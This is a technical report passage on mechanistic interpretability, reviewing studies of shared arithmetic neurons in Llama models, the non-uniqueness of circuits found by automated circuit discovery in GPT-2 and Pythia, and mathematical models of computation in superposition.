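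The most direct evidence about whether models reuse the same arithmetic mechanisms across formats comes from Naganna and colleagues, who gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Accuracy varied a lot with the format. Llama-3-8B got 75% of a set of multiplications right as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems. This could mean that the model has a separate arithmetic mechanism for each format, or that it has one mechanism that doesn't always get the right input.

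Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those near the top of all three lists. The overlap was greatest when each list had about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it shrank as they added lower-ranked neurons. So the three formats seem to share a core set of neurons, while the lower-ranked neurons seem more specific to a format.

Ablating only the shared neurons made faithfulness collapse in every format, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers, and setting the others there to their average activations, preserved nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction once the lists included roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Performance on multiplication and division recovered more gradually as the lists grew.

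Finally, they looked for calculations that the model got right in one format but wrong in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

They conclude that the failures come from different activations in one shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The repair is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A neuron's output vector is the same in every format, so activations that push towards 158 in one run will tend to push towards 158 in any other, and copying them may just supply the answer. The case for a shared circuit depends more on the ablations and the overlap between the lists.

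The reuse seems to extend beyond ordinary sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that help with both addition and questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Ablating them cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other MLP neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%.

The keep-only experiment left the attention heads and all the earlier layers in place, so the set of neurons is sufficient only once the rest of the model has supplied the operands. The experiment also replaced the other neurons' activations with averages, which makes the test easier to pass than setting them to zero.

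Most of the evidence on whether the arithmetic neurons interact weakly with the rest of the model concerns their inputs. Nikankin and colleagues found three attention heads that serve all four operators, each copying information from one token (the first operand, the operator or the second operand). When the researchers blocked the attention that could have brought other information to those tokens, the circuit worked just as well. This is a narrow interface for a part with thousands of neurons. It's less clear how much the arithmetic neurons affect the rest of the model when it isn't doing arithmetic.

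### Operators and single heuristics

The four operators are much harder to separate. If addition and subtraction each use 3,200 neurons and share about 2,240 of them, ablating all of addition's neurons would remove about 70% of subtraction's. Ablating only the other 960 or so addition neurons would spare subtraction's but leave about 70% of addition's in place. The shared votes in network B cause the same problem.

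Some of the sharing is probably real reuse, because a neuron that pushes the output towards numbers between 150 and 180 is useful for any operator whose result falls there. Naganna and colleagues also found that a single probe could read the answers to all four operators, so the model seems to represent their results in a similar form. If so, there may be no separate subtraction module, and subtraction may use much of the same machinery as the other operators with different inputs.

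A single heuristic fails the sufficiency test by definition. Results on selective damage depend on the rule. Du and colleagues trained a classifier to rank their 320 neurons by importance for each digit of the result. When they zeroed the top neurons for results ending in 6, for example, accuracy fell sharply on prompts with those results and only mildly on others.

They could also replace one digit of the answer with another. They set the top 50 neurons for the original digit to zero and the top 50 for the new digit to their usual activations for that digit. This changed the last digit as intended in 81% of cases on average, and the tens digit in 68%. So changing the neurons for particular digits can control the model's answer fairly precisely.

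Yet these groups must overlap, because ten digits with 50 neurons each would need 500 neurons, and there are only 320. The success rate of a swap also depended on the digits. Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked 95% of the time, but changing it to a 4 worked only 30%. Ten independent rules wouldn't obviously explain this difference. It fits better with accounts in which the neurons jointly carry out one algorithm, such as those in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) and *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025).

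Single heuristics don't do well on weak interaction either. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) reports that important neurons in lower layers strengthen the activations of important neurons in higher layers. The votes in a real model are therefore less independent than those in network B, and removing one can change the size of others.

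The three formats reuse the same neurons, but the neurons' labels are less stable. Naganna and colleagues applied the labelling procedure to the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B, separately for each format, and grouped the labels into families such as "result range" or "operand digits". Averaged over the operators, only 30.6% of the neurons they could label had exactly the same families in all three formats. The figure was 54% for addition and 20% for multiplication. These figures are far above chance, and most neurons kept some of their families, so the labels aren't arbitrary. But the heuristics assigned to a neuron may differ slightly between an equation and a word problem.

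Part of the difficulty may come from using neurons as the unit, since separate rules can share neurons through superposition. Du and colleagues suggest this is why removing one digit's neurons also slightly hurt performance on other prompts. A neuron with several labels could instead be carrying out a single rule missing from the list of heuristics, like the neuron for 250 to 259. Ablating whole neurons can't distinguish these cases.

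## What circuit discovery finds when several circuits suffice for one task

Nikankin and colleagues first found a circuit for arithmetic and then studied the neurons inside it. That order makes sense if the model has only one circuit for the task, but if it has several, another search could return different parts, and findings about either set would describe only one way of dividing the model.

### How a search chooses edges

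An automated search starts from the graph of all the model's components and connections. For GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, this graph has about 32,500 connections. A typical circuit contains a few per cent of them.

Chen and colleagues tried four search methods. One of them, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards, ablating one edge at a time. If this changes the model's output probabilities by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge and tests the next one on the smaller graph. The result can therefore depend on the order in which edges are tested. If two heads supply the same information, ACDC may discard the one it tests first and then have to keep the other.

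Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, then keeps the highest-ranked edges. The other two methods, Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, train a mask over the edges, much as Csordás and colleagues trained a mask over weights. Each edge *e* has an adjustable number *l*ₑ, which a function σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. Training adds random noise, so two runs can end with different masks. Edge Pruning replaces the values on discarded edges with averages or with activations from other prompts. DiscoGP sets them to zero, so it finds sheaves.

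To look for alternatives to a sheaf *R*, Chen and colleagues run DiscoGP again with an extra penalty:

overlap penalty = (1/|*E*|) × Σ σ(*l*ₑ), summed over the edges *e* in *R*

|*E*| is the number of edges in the whole graph. Every edge that *R* already uses now costs more, so if two edges would help equally, the search prefers the one outside *R*.

### Two sheaves for one task

The main test is indirect object identification, a standard task in this field. GPT-2 has to continue a text such as "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to". The answer counts as right if "Jason" gets a higher probability than "Dustin", so guessing scores 50%.

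With the penalty, Chen and colleagues found two sheaves that both scored 100%. One has 1,158 edges and the other 1,289. Together they contain 2,351 different edges and share 96 of them, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other benchmarks, most of them about grammatical agreement, the pairs overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0% and scored between 91% and 100%.

The two sheaves share about twice as many edges as chance predicts, although Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. The smaller sheaf contains 3.56% of all edges, so if the larger sheaf's 1,289 edges were a random selection, about 46 of them would also be in the smaller one. The actual number is 96, even though the penalty discouraged overlap, and random variation would rarely add more than 20 to the expected 46.

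The difference is much larger without the penalty. Two runs without it, using different random seeds, gave sheaves of 897 and 971 edges that shared 292 edges, about eleven times the roughly 27 expected by chance.

The low overlap also applies only to edges. The two penalised sheaves share 64% of their combined nodes, though two random selections of that size would already share about 54%, because each sheaf contains around 70% of all nodes. The sheaves use many of the same heads and layers but connect them differently. They therefore differ far less if we define a module as a set of heads than if we define it as a set of connections.

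### The edges that every sheaf shares

Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search until they had 20 sheaves, with an average of about 930 edges and an accuracy of 99.6%. Together, the sheaves used 7,382 different edges, only 11 of which appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues conclude that repeated searches don't converge on a common core.

The share of common edges was bound to fall, because each new sheaf can only add edges to the total and remove them from the intersection. Whether the intersection keeps shrinking matters more. It fell to 11 edges at the sixteenth sheaf and stayed there for the last four. If the sheaves were random selections of this size, we would expect no edge to appear in all 20.

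With everything else set to zero, these 11 edges score over 90%, so the other 900 or so edges in an average sheaf account for roughly the last ten points. Because the overlap measure counts every edge equally, two sheaves can have a very low overlap and still share the edges that contribute most to the score.

From the 11 edges, Chen and colleagues extracted a sheaf of just three, which scores 86.7% alone. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to one attention head in a late layer, and from that head to the output. They then removed these edges from the full model and left all the others in place:

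| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single edge is indispensable, as Chen and colleagues stress, but removing any two lowers accuracy to about 31%, even with more than 32,000 other edges still active. That is worse than guessing, so the model now tends to score the wrong name higher. The model behaves as if it needs at least two of the three edges, which is odd for a chain, where one cut should do as much damage as two.

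When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges from the search, DiscoGP could no longer find a sheaf that scored above 80% on the whole task. It succeeded only after they split the prompts by template. The right answer is always the first name mentioned in one template, as in the example with Jason and Dustin, and always the second in the other. The researchers take this as evidence that the three edges are essential only when one treats the task as a single unit.

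A simpler possibility is that the sheaves for the separate templates do an easier task than the one they are supposed to explain. On prompts from one template, a sheaf that always favours the first name scores 100% without detecting which name the text repeats. Running each sheaf on the other template would settle this, since a sheaf with a fixed preference for one position would score close to 0% there.

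### How much a circuit has to reproduce

The other search methods give unstable results too. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer, the resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run. Changing the names in the prompts changed the circuit that EAP found, although the task doesn't depend on which names are used.

The overlap between circuits found by Edge Pruning depended heavily on the goal. The usual goal is to match the full model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and with it the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.340. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the right name, the lowest overlap fell to 0.064.

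They regard the stability under the stricter goal as misleading, because matching every probability also preserves edges unrelated to the task. But the looser goal may be too easy to meet. In network B, with its ten weak votes, many circuits gave the right answer but only one reproduced the full logit. Edge Pruning shows the same tendency, though an overlap of 0.340 is far below what a unique circuit would give.

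### The subset-sum argument

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect several circuits, starting from the fact that different sets of numbers can have the same sum. Suppose six edges add 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 to the right answer's logit, and a circuit consists of any two of them. There are 15 pairs but only nine possible totals, from 1.2 to 2.8, so some pairs must have the same total. Three pairs with no edge in common add up to 2.0.

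A real circuit has to work on many prompts. The proof therefore gives every edge a list of *D* numbers, which are its contributions to the outputs on all the prompts. A circuit's effect is the sum of the lists of its edges. The proof then divides the space of possible sums into cells of width δ and compares two counts:

number of circuits with *s* edges = *E*! / (*s*! (*E* − *s*)!)

number of cells ≤ (⌈2*sB*/δ⌉ + 1)^*D*

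*E* is the number of edges in the graph, and *B* is the largest contribution an edge can make. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell, so their outputs differ by at most δ.

This doesn't guarantee low overlap, since the two circuits could differ in a single edge. But only a limited number of circuits overlap heavily with any given circuit. If a cell contains more circuits than that, at least one pair in it must have low overlap.

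Finally, if the right answer's logit exceeds every other logit by at least γ, and no logit changes by as much as γ/2, the right answer still has the highest logit, so the model still answers correctly. For example, with a lead of 2.0 and changes of at most 0.9, the lead can't fall below 0.2.

The argument assumes that the edges' contributions add up almost linearly, that the full model has a clear margin on every prompt, and that the circuit's logits stay close to the full model's. The third assumption is most of what we would want the proof to show. The counting step shows only that two circuits resemble each other. In the example with six edges, the three pairs agree perfectly, but they all give the wrong answer if the strongest wrong answer has a logit of 2.2.

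Linearity is doubtful as well. A linear approximation works for small changes, and a sheaf sets around 97% of the edges to zero.

The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof counts one edge for each head and each MLP layer, or 156 in GPT-2 small, which allows at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any given size. If each prompt supplies one number and each number can fall into ten cells, 46 prompts create 10⁴⁶ cells, more than the number of circuits. The graph in the experiments has far more edges, so the guarantee would cover more prompts there. Matching sums may also exist without any guarantee, because prompts from the same template probably get similar contributions from each edge. The theorem makes non-unique circuits plausible, but it doesn't prove that GPT-2 has two faithful ones.

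### Backup heads and self-repair

Researchers already knew that GPT-2 can do this task after losing important parts. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found backup heads, which take over when researchers ablate the heads that usually copy the name. Other researchers described a similar form of self-repair after the removal of a head or a whole layer and named it the hydra effect.

Chen and colleagues argue that their sheaves differ from backup heads because all of the sheaves are active in the intact model. Their test can't establish this, because it sets everything outside a sheaf to zero. If the sheaf leaves out the main heads, the test removes them, which is when backup heads start to contribute. A sheaf made of backup heads could therefore score 100% even if the intact model hardly uses them. Ruling this out would require measuring what each sheaf contributes while the rest of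 the model runs normally.

Self-repair may also explain why the model copes so well with the loss of one core edge.

### Circuits that differ in structure and agree in function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) examines whether circuits with different edges also compute different things. It uses a copying task in which the rule stays the same while the words change. The model's input is five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The correct output is the target word.

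They used five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each word occurs in it. They drew the words for the task from four frequency bands, with a mixture of all four as a fifth condition, and ran each search on three fresh samples of words. This gave 75 ACDC circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, and two from different bands by 36.6%. Across the five models, this gap ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. The band affects which edges ACDC selects, but repeating the search with new words from the same band changes the circuit almost as much as switching to a different band.

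Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested the circuits on words from other bands. In the four larger models, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% to 97% on the more common words. Circuits from the more common bands scored 72% to 92% on the rarer words, with the lowest score in the largest model. They attribute this gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges of the others. That seems plausible, because on a second task, subject-verb agreement, circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and the gap reversed in four of the five models.

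The universal core, the set of edges that appear in all five conditions, reaches only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appear in at least three conditions close at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit. Each search seems to leave out a few useful edges because another route can replace them, so the universal core lacks useful edges that the majority set includes.

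Another of their results is harder to interpret. They added "band-specific" edges to the universal core and compared the accuracy gain on the edges' own band with the gain on the other bands. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the edges' own band and 0.733 on the others, a ratio of 97%. The paper defines these edges as those found in only one condition. But in all five models, the gain on the edges' own band equals, to two decimals, the gap between the universal core and the full circuit. The test therefore probably added every edge outside the core, including many that several bands share, which would make the high ratio less surprising.

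Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied the residual stream at the final position from a run on one band into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time for every combination of bands. This was at the layer where copying worked best, which was late in every model. By then the stream may already contain the answer, so the result is little evidence of how the model found it.

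### Counting edges or counting sources

The evaluation method can hide all of these differences. Suppose a head has 400 outgoing edges and the circuit includes three of them. An edge-level evaluation keeps only those three intact, while a source-level evaluation keeps all 400 because the head is the source of at least one selected edge.

According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use source-level evaluation or something close to it. When they evaluated the universal core both ways, the source-level score was 22 percentage points higher in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest. An incomplete set of edges can therefore look almost perfectly faithful. Source-level evaluation would also hide much of the difference between Chen and colleagues' two sheaves, because they share far more nodes than edges.

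### A check with two known mechanisms

Finding no functional difference means little if the tests couldn't have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control, a case in which they knew two mechanisms existed. They trained small four-layer transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. After the other, it has to ignore the prompt and answer from a fixed table it memorised in training.

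Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, a direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different parts of the model. Removing attention heads damaged copying but left the memorised answers intact, and removing MLP layers did the reverse.

The usual procedure then clearly distinguished the two rules in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

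So the procedure can recognise two mechanisms, at least when one depends on attention and the other on MLP layers. Arithmetic heuristics, which share many neurons, would be a harder test. In the main experiment, the procedure could miss advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on the model.

The two studies used different tests, so this one does not refute Chen and colleagues. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the activations on discarded edges with activations from other prompts. When they used zeros instead, their circuits in the larger models fell to near chance, so those circuits are not sheaves. Chen and colleagues report no transfer tests between their sheaves, so they show that the edges differ but not that the computations do.

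### One circuit with several mechanisms inside

A search can also make the opposite error and merge separate mechanisms into one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. The researchers ran EAP-IG, a refined version of EAP, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with examples of addition, entity binding, or both in equal numbers, and kept the top 5% of edges.

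| Examples used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A negative score means the circuit does worse than a model with everything ablated. Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. A researcher could not tell from the mixed circuit's scores that it contains two mechanisms.

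Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both the addition circuit and the entity-binding circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Since the circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit contains 43% of the addition circuit's edges. Yet it is just as faithful on addition as the addition circuit, so more than half of the addition circuit's edges were replaceable.

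Rai and colleagues suspected that ordinary tasks contain similar mixtures. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant. Then they tested whether a circuit from one variant worked on another, and counted it as a failure if it scored lower than the second variant's own circuit by more than the noise in the test.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
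|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs, three models | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of the 136 pairs, 43 transfer in both directions, seven in neither, and the rest in only one. Only the seven that fail in both directions are clear evidence of separate mechanisms, because when transfer works one way, one circuit may include the other. In Llama, for example, a circuit for sums of three numbers also handles sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two doesn't handle sums of three. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task.

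Sequence completion, a copying task, transferred in both directions every time. This agrees with Bayat Makou and colleagues, who varied only word frequency and found broad transfer. Changing a prompt's structure seems more likely to bring in different mechanisms.

Some of the failures are gradual. In another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list has a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth. In between, circuits transfer less well and overlap less as their positions get further apart. That would fit a pool of rules, many of them shared by neighbouring positions, better than two mechanisms with a clear boundary between them.

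Overlap is again a poor guide to function. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. It was noticeably lower, at 0.45, for pairs that failed in both directions.

### Grouping the examples before the search

Rai and colleagues propose dividing the examples into groups before looking for circuits. For each example, they record which edges matter most according to EAP-IG. They then cluster examples with similar records and search for circuits separately on each group.

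The method separated different tasks perfectly. In GPT-2, for instance, it divided a mixture of name prompts and sequence prompts into seven clusters, each containing examples from only one task.

Within a task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction, 87% to 100% of the examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, where random assignment would give 50%. But the circuits clearly specialised in different variants for only four of the seven pairs, and partly for a fifth. Random groups showed such specialisation for two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than a random split. Rai and colleagues also gave the algorithm the number of variants in each mixture, which a researcher with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know.

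The clusters are presented as hypotheses about mechanisms, and the numbers don't support a stronger claim. There may be no correct number of groups for an ensemble of heuristics, because the rules that apply to "226 − 68" overlap with those that apply to "226 − 70", and the set of rules that apply changes gradually from one prompt to the next.

### Several explanations of one tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several circuits reproduced this network's output without error. Because every circuit could be listed, this result can't be due to a faulty search, which is always a possible explanation in a language model.

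A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations. An interpretation assigns the value 0 or 1 to the activations of some neurons and treats those neurons as logic gates. It is valid if each gate's output always matches the value assigned to its neuron's activation. For example, XOR can be described as "*a* or *b*, but not both" or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". Both descriptions give the right outputs through different intermediate steps.

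Méloux and colleagues then worked in the other direction, starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons that might implement it. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly in the same network, and each passed in several places.

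Some of this ambiguity arises because the problem is so small. Two binary inputs have only four combinations. If a neuron has a different activation for each, a researcher could read it as any of 14 logical functions, and only its fit with other neurons narrows the choice. A language model has far more possible inputs, which could rule out many interpretations. Chen and colleagues also point out that circuits in these small networks are a different kind of object from those in a transformer.

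Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. One could accept any explanation that predicts what the network does and allows researchers to control it. That may be enough for predicting a model's answers, but it is less adequate for removing a module, because two equally good explanations could identify different parts to take out.

### Redundant copies or parts of one ensemble

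Removing a whole circuit can help distinguish redundant copies of a mechanism from different selections from one ensemble. Chen and colleagues report the accuracy of the edges that remain after they remove each sheaf, so their sheaves can be compared with the invented networks.

| Case | What remains after removing one circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Network C, two separate chains | The other chain | Right |
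| Network B, a circuit of seven votes | Three votes, a logit of 1.5 against 3.0 | Wrong |
| GPT-2, the sheaf with 1,158 edges | All other edges, including 93% of the larger sheaf | 46.2%, close to guessing |

GPT-2 looks more like network B. Removing the smaller sheaf leaves 1,193 of the larger sheaf's 1,289 edges in place, but the model can't do the task. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or the larger sheaf stops working when so many other connections are set to zero.

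The search method itself makes this outcome more likely. DiscoGP searches for complete sheaves, which means that the edges outside the sheaf should fail at the task. If they do fail, any other sheaf will normally have to reuse some edges from the first. A search with this goal would therefore tend to put both chains of network C into one sheaf, so it isn't well suited to finding redundant copies.

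A difference in edges between two circuits shows that the search had more than one acceptable answer, but not that the model has two mechanisms. To show that it has two, we would need to find that each circuit fails on inputs the other handles, or that the model can still do the task when either one is removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly distinguish real duplication in the model from an unstable search and from a choice between equally good subgraphs. They note that only targeted ablation of several circuits could provide specific evidence of duplication.

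For practical purposes, they recommend repeating a search and keeping the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their experiments. With a heuristic ensemble, however, a majority vote favours the strongest rules. If most searches left out a weak heuristic, the final circuit would lack it, even if the intact model uses it on every prompt.

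## How a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons

Most circuit searches treat a whole MLP layer as one node, so they can't show how the heuristics inside the layer share its neurons. This sharing may be one reason many arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B got several labels. Mathematical constructions and small trained networks can show how much sharing is possible and how it would affect a module made of neurons.

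So far, this report has described superposition as a way to store features, but a layer also has to compute with them. A layer can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons by spreading each function over neurons that also help compute other functions. This is called computation in superposition.

### Every pair of features at once

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, start with a simple task. A layer receives *m* features, each either 0 or 1, and has to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are present. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair:

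AND(*x*₁, *x*₂) = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so this takes 499,500 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues need far fewer neurons when *m* is large, provided that at most a small number *s* of features are present at once. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron's activation is then one less than the number of features present in its subset, or zero if none are present. To read the AND of two features, they average the activations of the neurons connected to both.

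Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each feature connects to each neuron with a probability of 0.05. A given pair then shares about 25 neurons. If three features are present, the average readings are:

| Features present | Reading for the pair | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Both of the pair and one other | 1.05 | 1 |
| One of the pair and two others | 0.10 | 0 |
| Three others | 0.007 | 0 |

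The errors are small because few neurons contribute to them. In the first row, a neuron contributes too much only if its subset also includes the third feature, and the chance of that is 5%. In the last row, a neuron contributes to the error only if its subset includes at least two of the three other features.

In the general construction, the connection probability is log²*m*/√*d* for a layer with *d* neurons. A wider layer therefore has fewer coincidences, but each pair still shares about log⁴*m* neurons. The error is at most about *s*² log²*m*/√*d*.

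The logarithms are there because the construction has to work for every pair of features, including bad cases that an average would hide. Among half a million pairs, a few will share unusually few neurons, or share most of them with some third feature. To keep the reading error below ε for every pair, the proof uses about log⁸*m*/ε² neurons. With natural logarithms and no other constants, log⁸*m* is about 5 million for 1,000 features, ten times more than the obvious solution needs. The two are about equal at 10,000 features, and the construction saves neurons only beyond that. The result therefore describes how the number of neurons grows with the number of features, and doesn't give a realistic count for a small layer.

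In a real model, the input features would themselves be in superposition. The layer then has to read each feature with a dot product, which is off by about 1/√*d*. A neuron connected to *m*/√*d* features adds up that many errors with random signs, for a total of about

√(*m*/√*d*) × 1/√*d* = √*m* / *d*^(3/4)

This stays small only if *d* is at least about *m*^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. For a million features, that is 10,000 neurons for about 500 billion pairs. (One theorem in the paper gives √*m* instead, but the abstract and the construction for deep networks both use *m*^(2/3), which fits this estimate.)

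Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights computes the AND of every pair, in the sense that some weighted sum of its neurons approximates each one. Nothing in such a network uses these values. Finding a concept in a layer with a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has a mechanism for it.

### Rounding away the errors

The next layer would take these slightly wrong readings as input, and over many layers the errors could grow larger than the signal. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert an error-correction layer after each AND layer.

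This layer assigns each feature a random set of about √(*d*/*s*) neurons, with a random sign for each neuron in the set. It reads every feature from the noisy input and, for each one that is present, adds 1 or −1 to that feature's neurons according to their signs. Then it rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, which a combination of ReLUs can do. If noise has moved a value from 1 to 1.2, rounding brings it back to 1.

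Rounding works as long as the noise on each neuron stays below a third. If *s* is fixed, each neuron again combines the readings of about *m*/√*d* features, so *m* can again be at most about *d*^1.5. Errors also occur if three or more present features share a neuron and push its value past 2, but this is rare when few features are present.

A network of width *d* that alternates the two kinds of layer can emulate a logical circuit of width about *d*^1.5 for nearly all sparse inputs. Ignoring logarithms again, a network with 1,000 neurons per layer could run a circuit with about 31,600 logic gates per layer. GPT-2's output barely changes when researchers slightly alter its activations, which Hänni and colleagues cite as weak evidence that real models also correct errors.

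### A limit from counting

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves an upper limit for any such construction by counting the different tasks a network must be able to perform with the right weights.

Suppose a network has 1,000 input features and must compute 1,000 ANDs, chosen from the 499,500 possible pairs. Specifying each AND takes about 19 bits, so specifying the whole task takes about 19,000 bits. Different tasks need different weights, so the weights must hold at least that much information. If each weight stores 8 bits, the network needs about 2,400 weights, and a square weight matrix of that size connects about 49 neurons.

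In general, computing *m*′ functions takes at least about *m*′ log *m*′ weights and √(*m*′ log *m*′) neurons, so *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* functions. Adler and Shavit's construction comes close to the minimum number of neurons, using about √*m*′ × log *m*′. By contrast, the number of features that *n* neurons can represent without computing anything grows exponentially with *n*.

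The limit doesn't contradict the result for all pairs. Computing every pair is one fixed task, so the weights don't need to encode which pairs to compute. The readout selects a particular pair, and Hänni and colleagues don't count the readout weights.

### Whole circuits on shared neurons

A heuristic may need more than one AND. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the idea to small neural networks by compressing many of them into one large network. It concludes that the number that fit depends on the small networks' total parameter count, not their neuron count. Some of its mathematics was wrong, and errors in the large network's computation would have grown too fast over several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects the construction and keeps the main conclusion.

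In the corrected version, each neuron of a small circuit has copies on several neurons of the large network, and any two circuits overlap on at most one copy. Averaging the copies limits how much one circuit can disturb another. The largest error arises when active circuits leak into inactive ones, which pass this noise back to the active ones in the next layer. Inactive circuits still have their weights in the network, so the noise grows with the total number of circuits. ReLU stops most small leaks by setting slightly negative values to zero.

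If the large network has *D* neurons per layer, each circuit has *d*, and *z* circuits are active at once, the number that fit is at most about

*T* = *D*² / (*z*²*d*²)

ignoring logarithms and constants. Take a network with 1,000 neurons per layer and circuits with four. Without any sharing, 250 circuits would fit.

| Circuits active at once | Circuits that fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62,500 |
| 5 | 2,500 |
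| 16 | 244 |
| 30 | 69 |

With 16 or more circuits active, giving each circuit its own neurons would be better. The formula is for the worst case, in which every circuit must work on every input. If only the average error has to be small, the bound contains *z* instead of *z*², and there would be room for about 2,100 circuits with 30 active.

In practice, the gain has been smaller than the formula suggests. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the framework with hand-coded weights that rotate two-dimensional inputs. According to a comment under the post, the framework works when *T*(*d*/*D*)² is below 0.004, which allows little superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. In the network with 1,000 neurons per layer, this condition allows fewer than 250 circuits of width four, which would fit without sharing neurons.

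### One active function, then thirty

A smaller example shows why the number of active functions matters so much. Suppose a layer with 100 neurons computes 400 functions, and each function uses five neurons chosen at random, so each neuron serves 20 functions on average. An active function adds 1 to each of its five neurons, and we read any function by averaging the values of its five neurons.

When only one function is active, its reading is exactly 1. About 77% of the other functions share no neurons with it and read 0, 21% share one neuron and read 0.2, and 2% share two and read 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 separates the active function from almost all the others, because only about one in 1,700 shares three neurons with it.

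Now suppose thirty functions are active, and each neuron adds up whatever they contribute.

| | One active | Thirty active |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading of an active function | 1.00 | 2.45 |
| Average reading of an inactive function | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| Standard deviation of the inactive readings | 0.10 | 0.52 |

With the old threshold of 0.5, about 98% of the inactive functions would count as active. Raising the threshold to 1.9 reduces these errors, but about a fifth of the 370 inactive functions would still exceed it, and about four of the 30 active ones would fall below it. The new threshold would also miss a function that was the only one active.

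Adler and Shavit can extend their construction to *v* active features, but the required network size grows by a factor of about *v*2^*v*, which is over 30 billion for thirty features. A different method might need a smaller network. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), if a single linear map has to read every feature accurately, the required width grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, whatever the construction. Going from one to thirty would then take about 900 times the width, ignoring logarithmic factors. Nonlinear readouts can need much less width.

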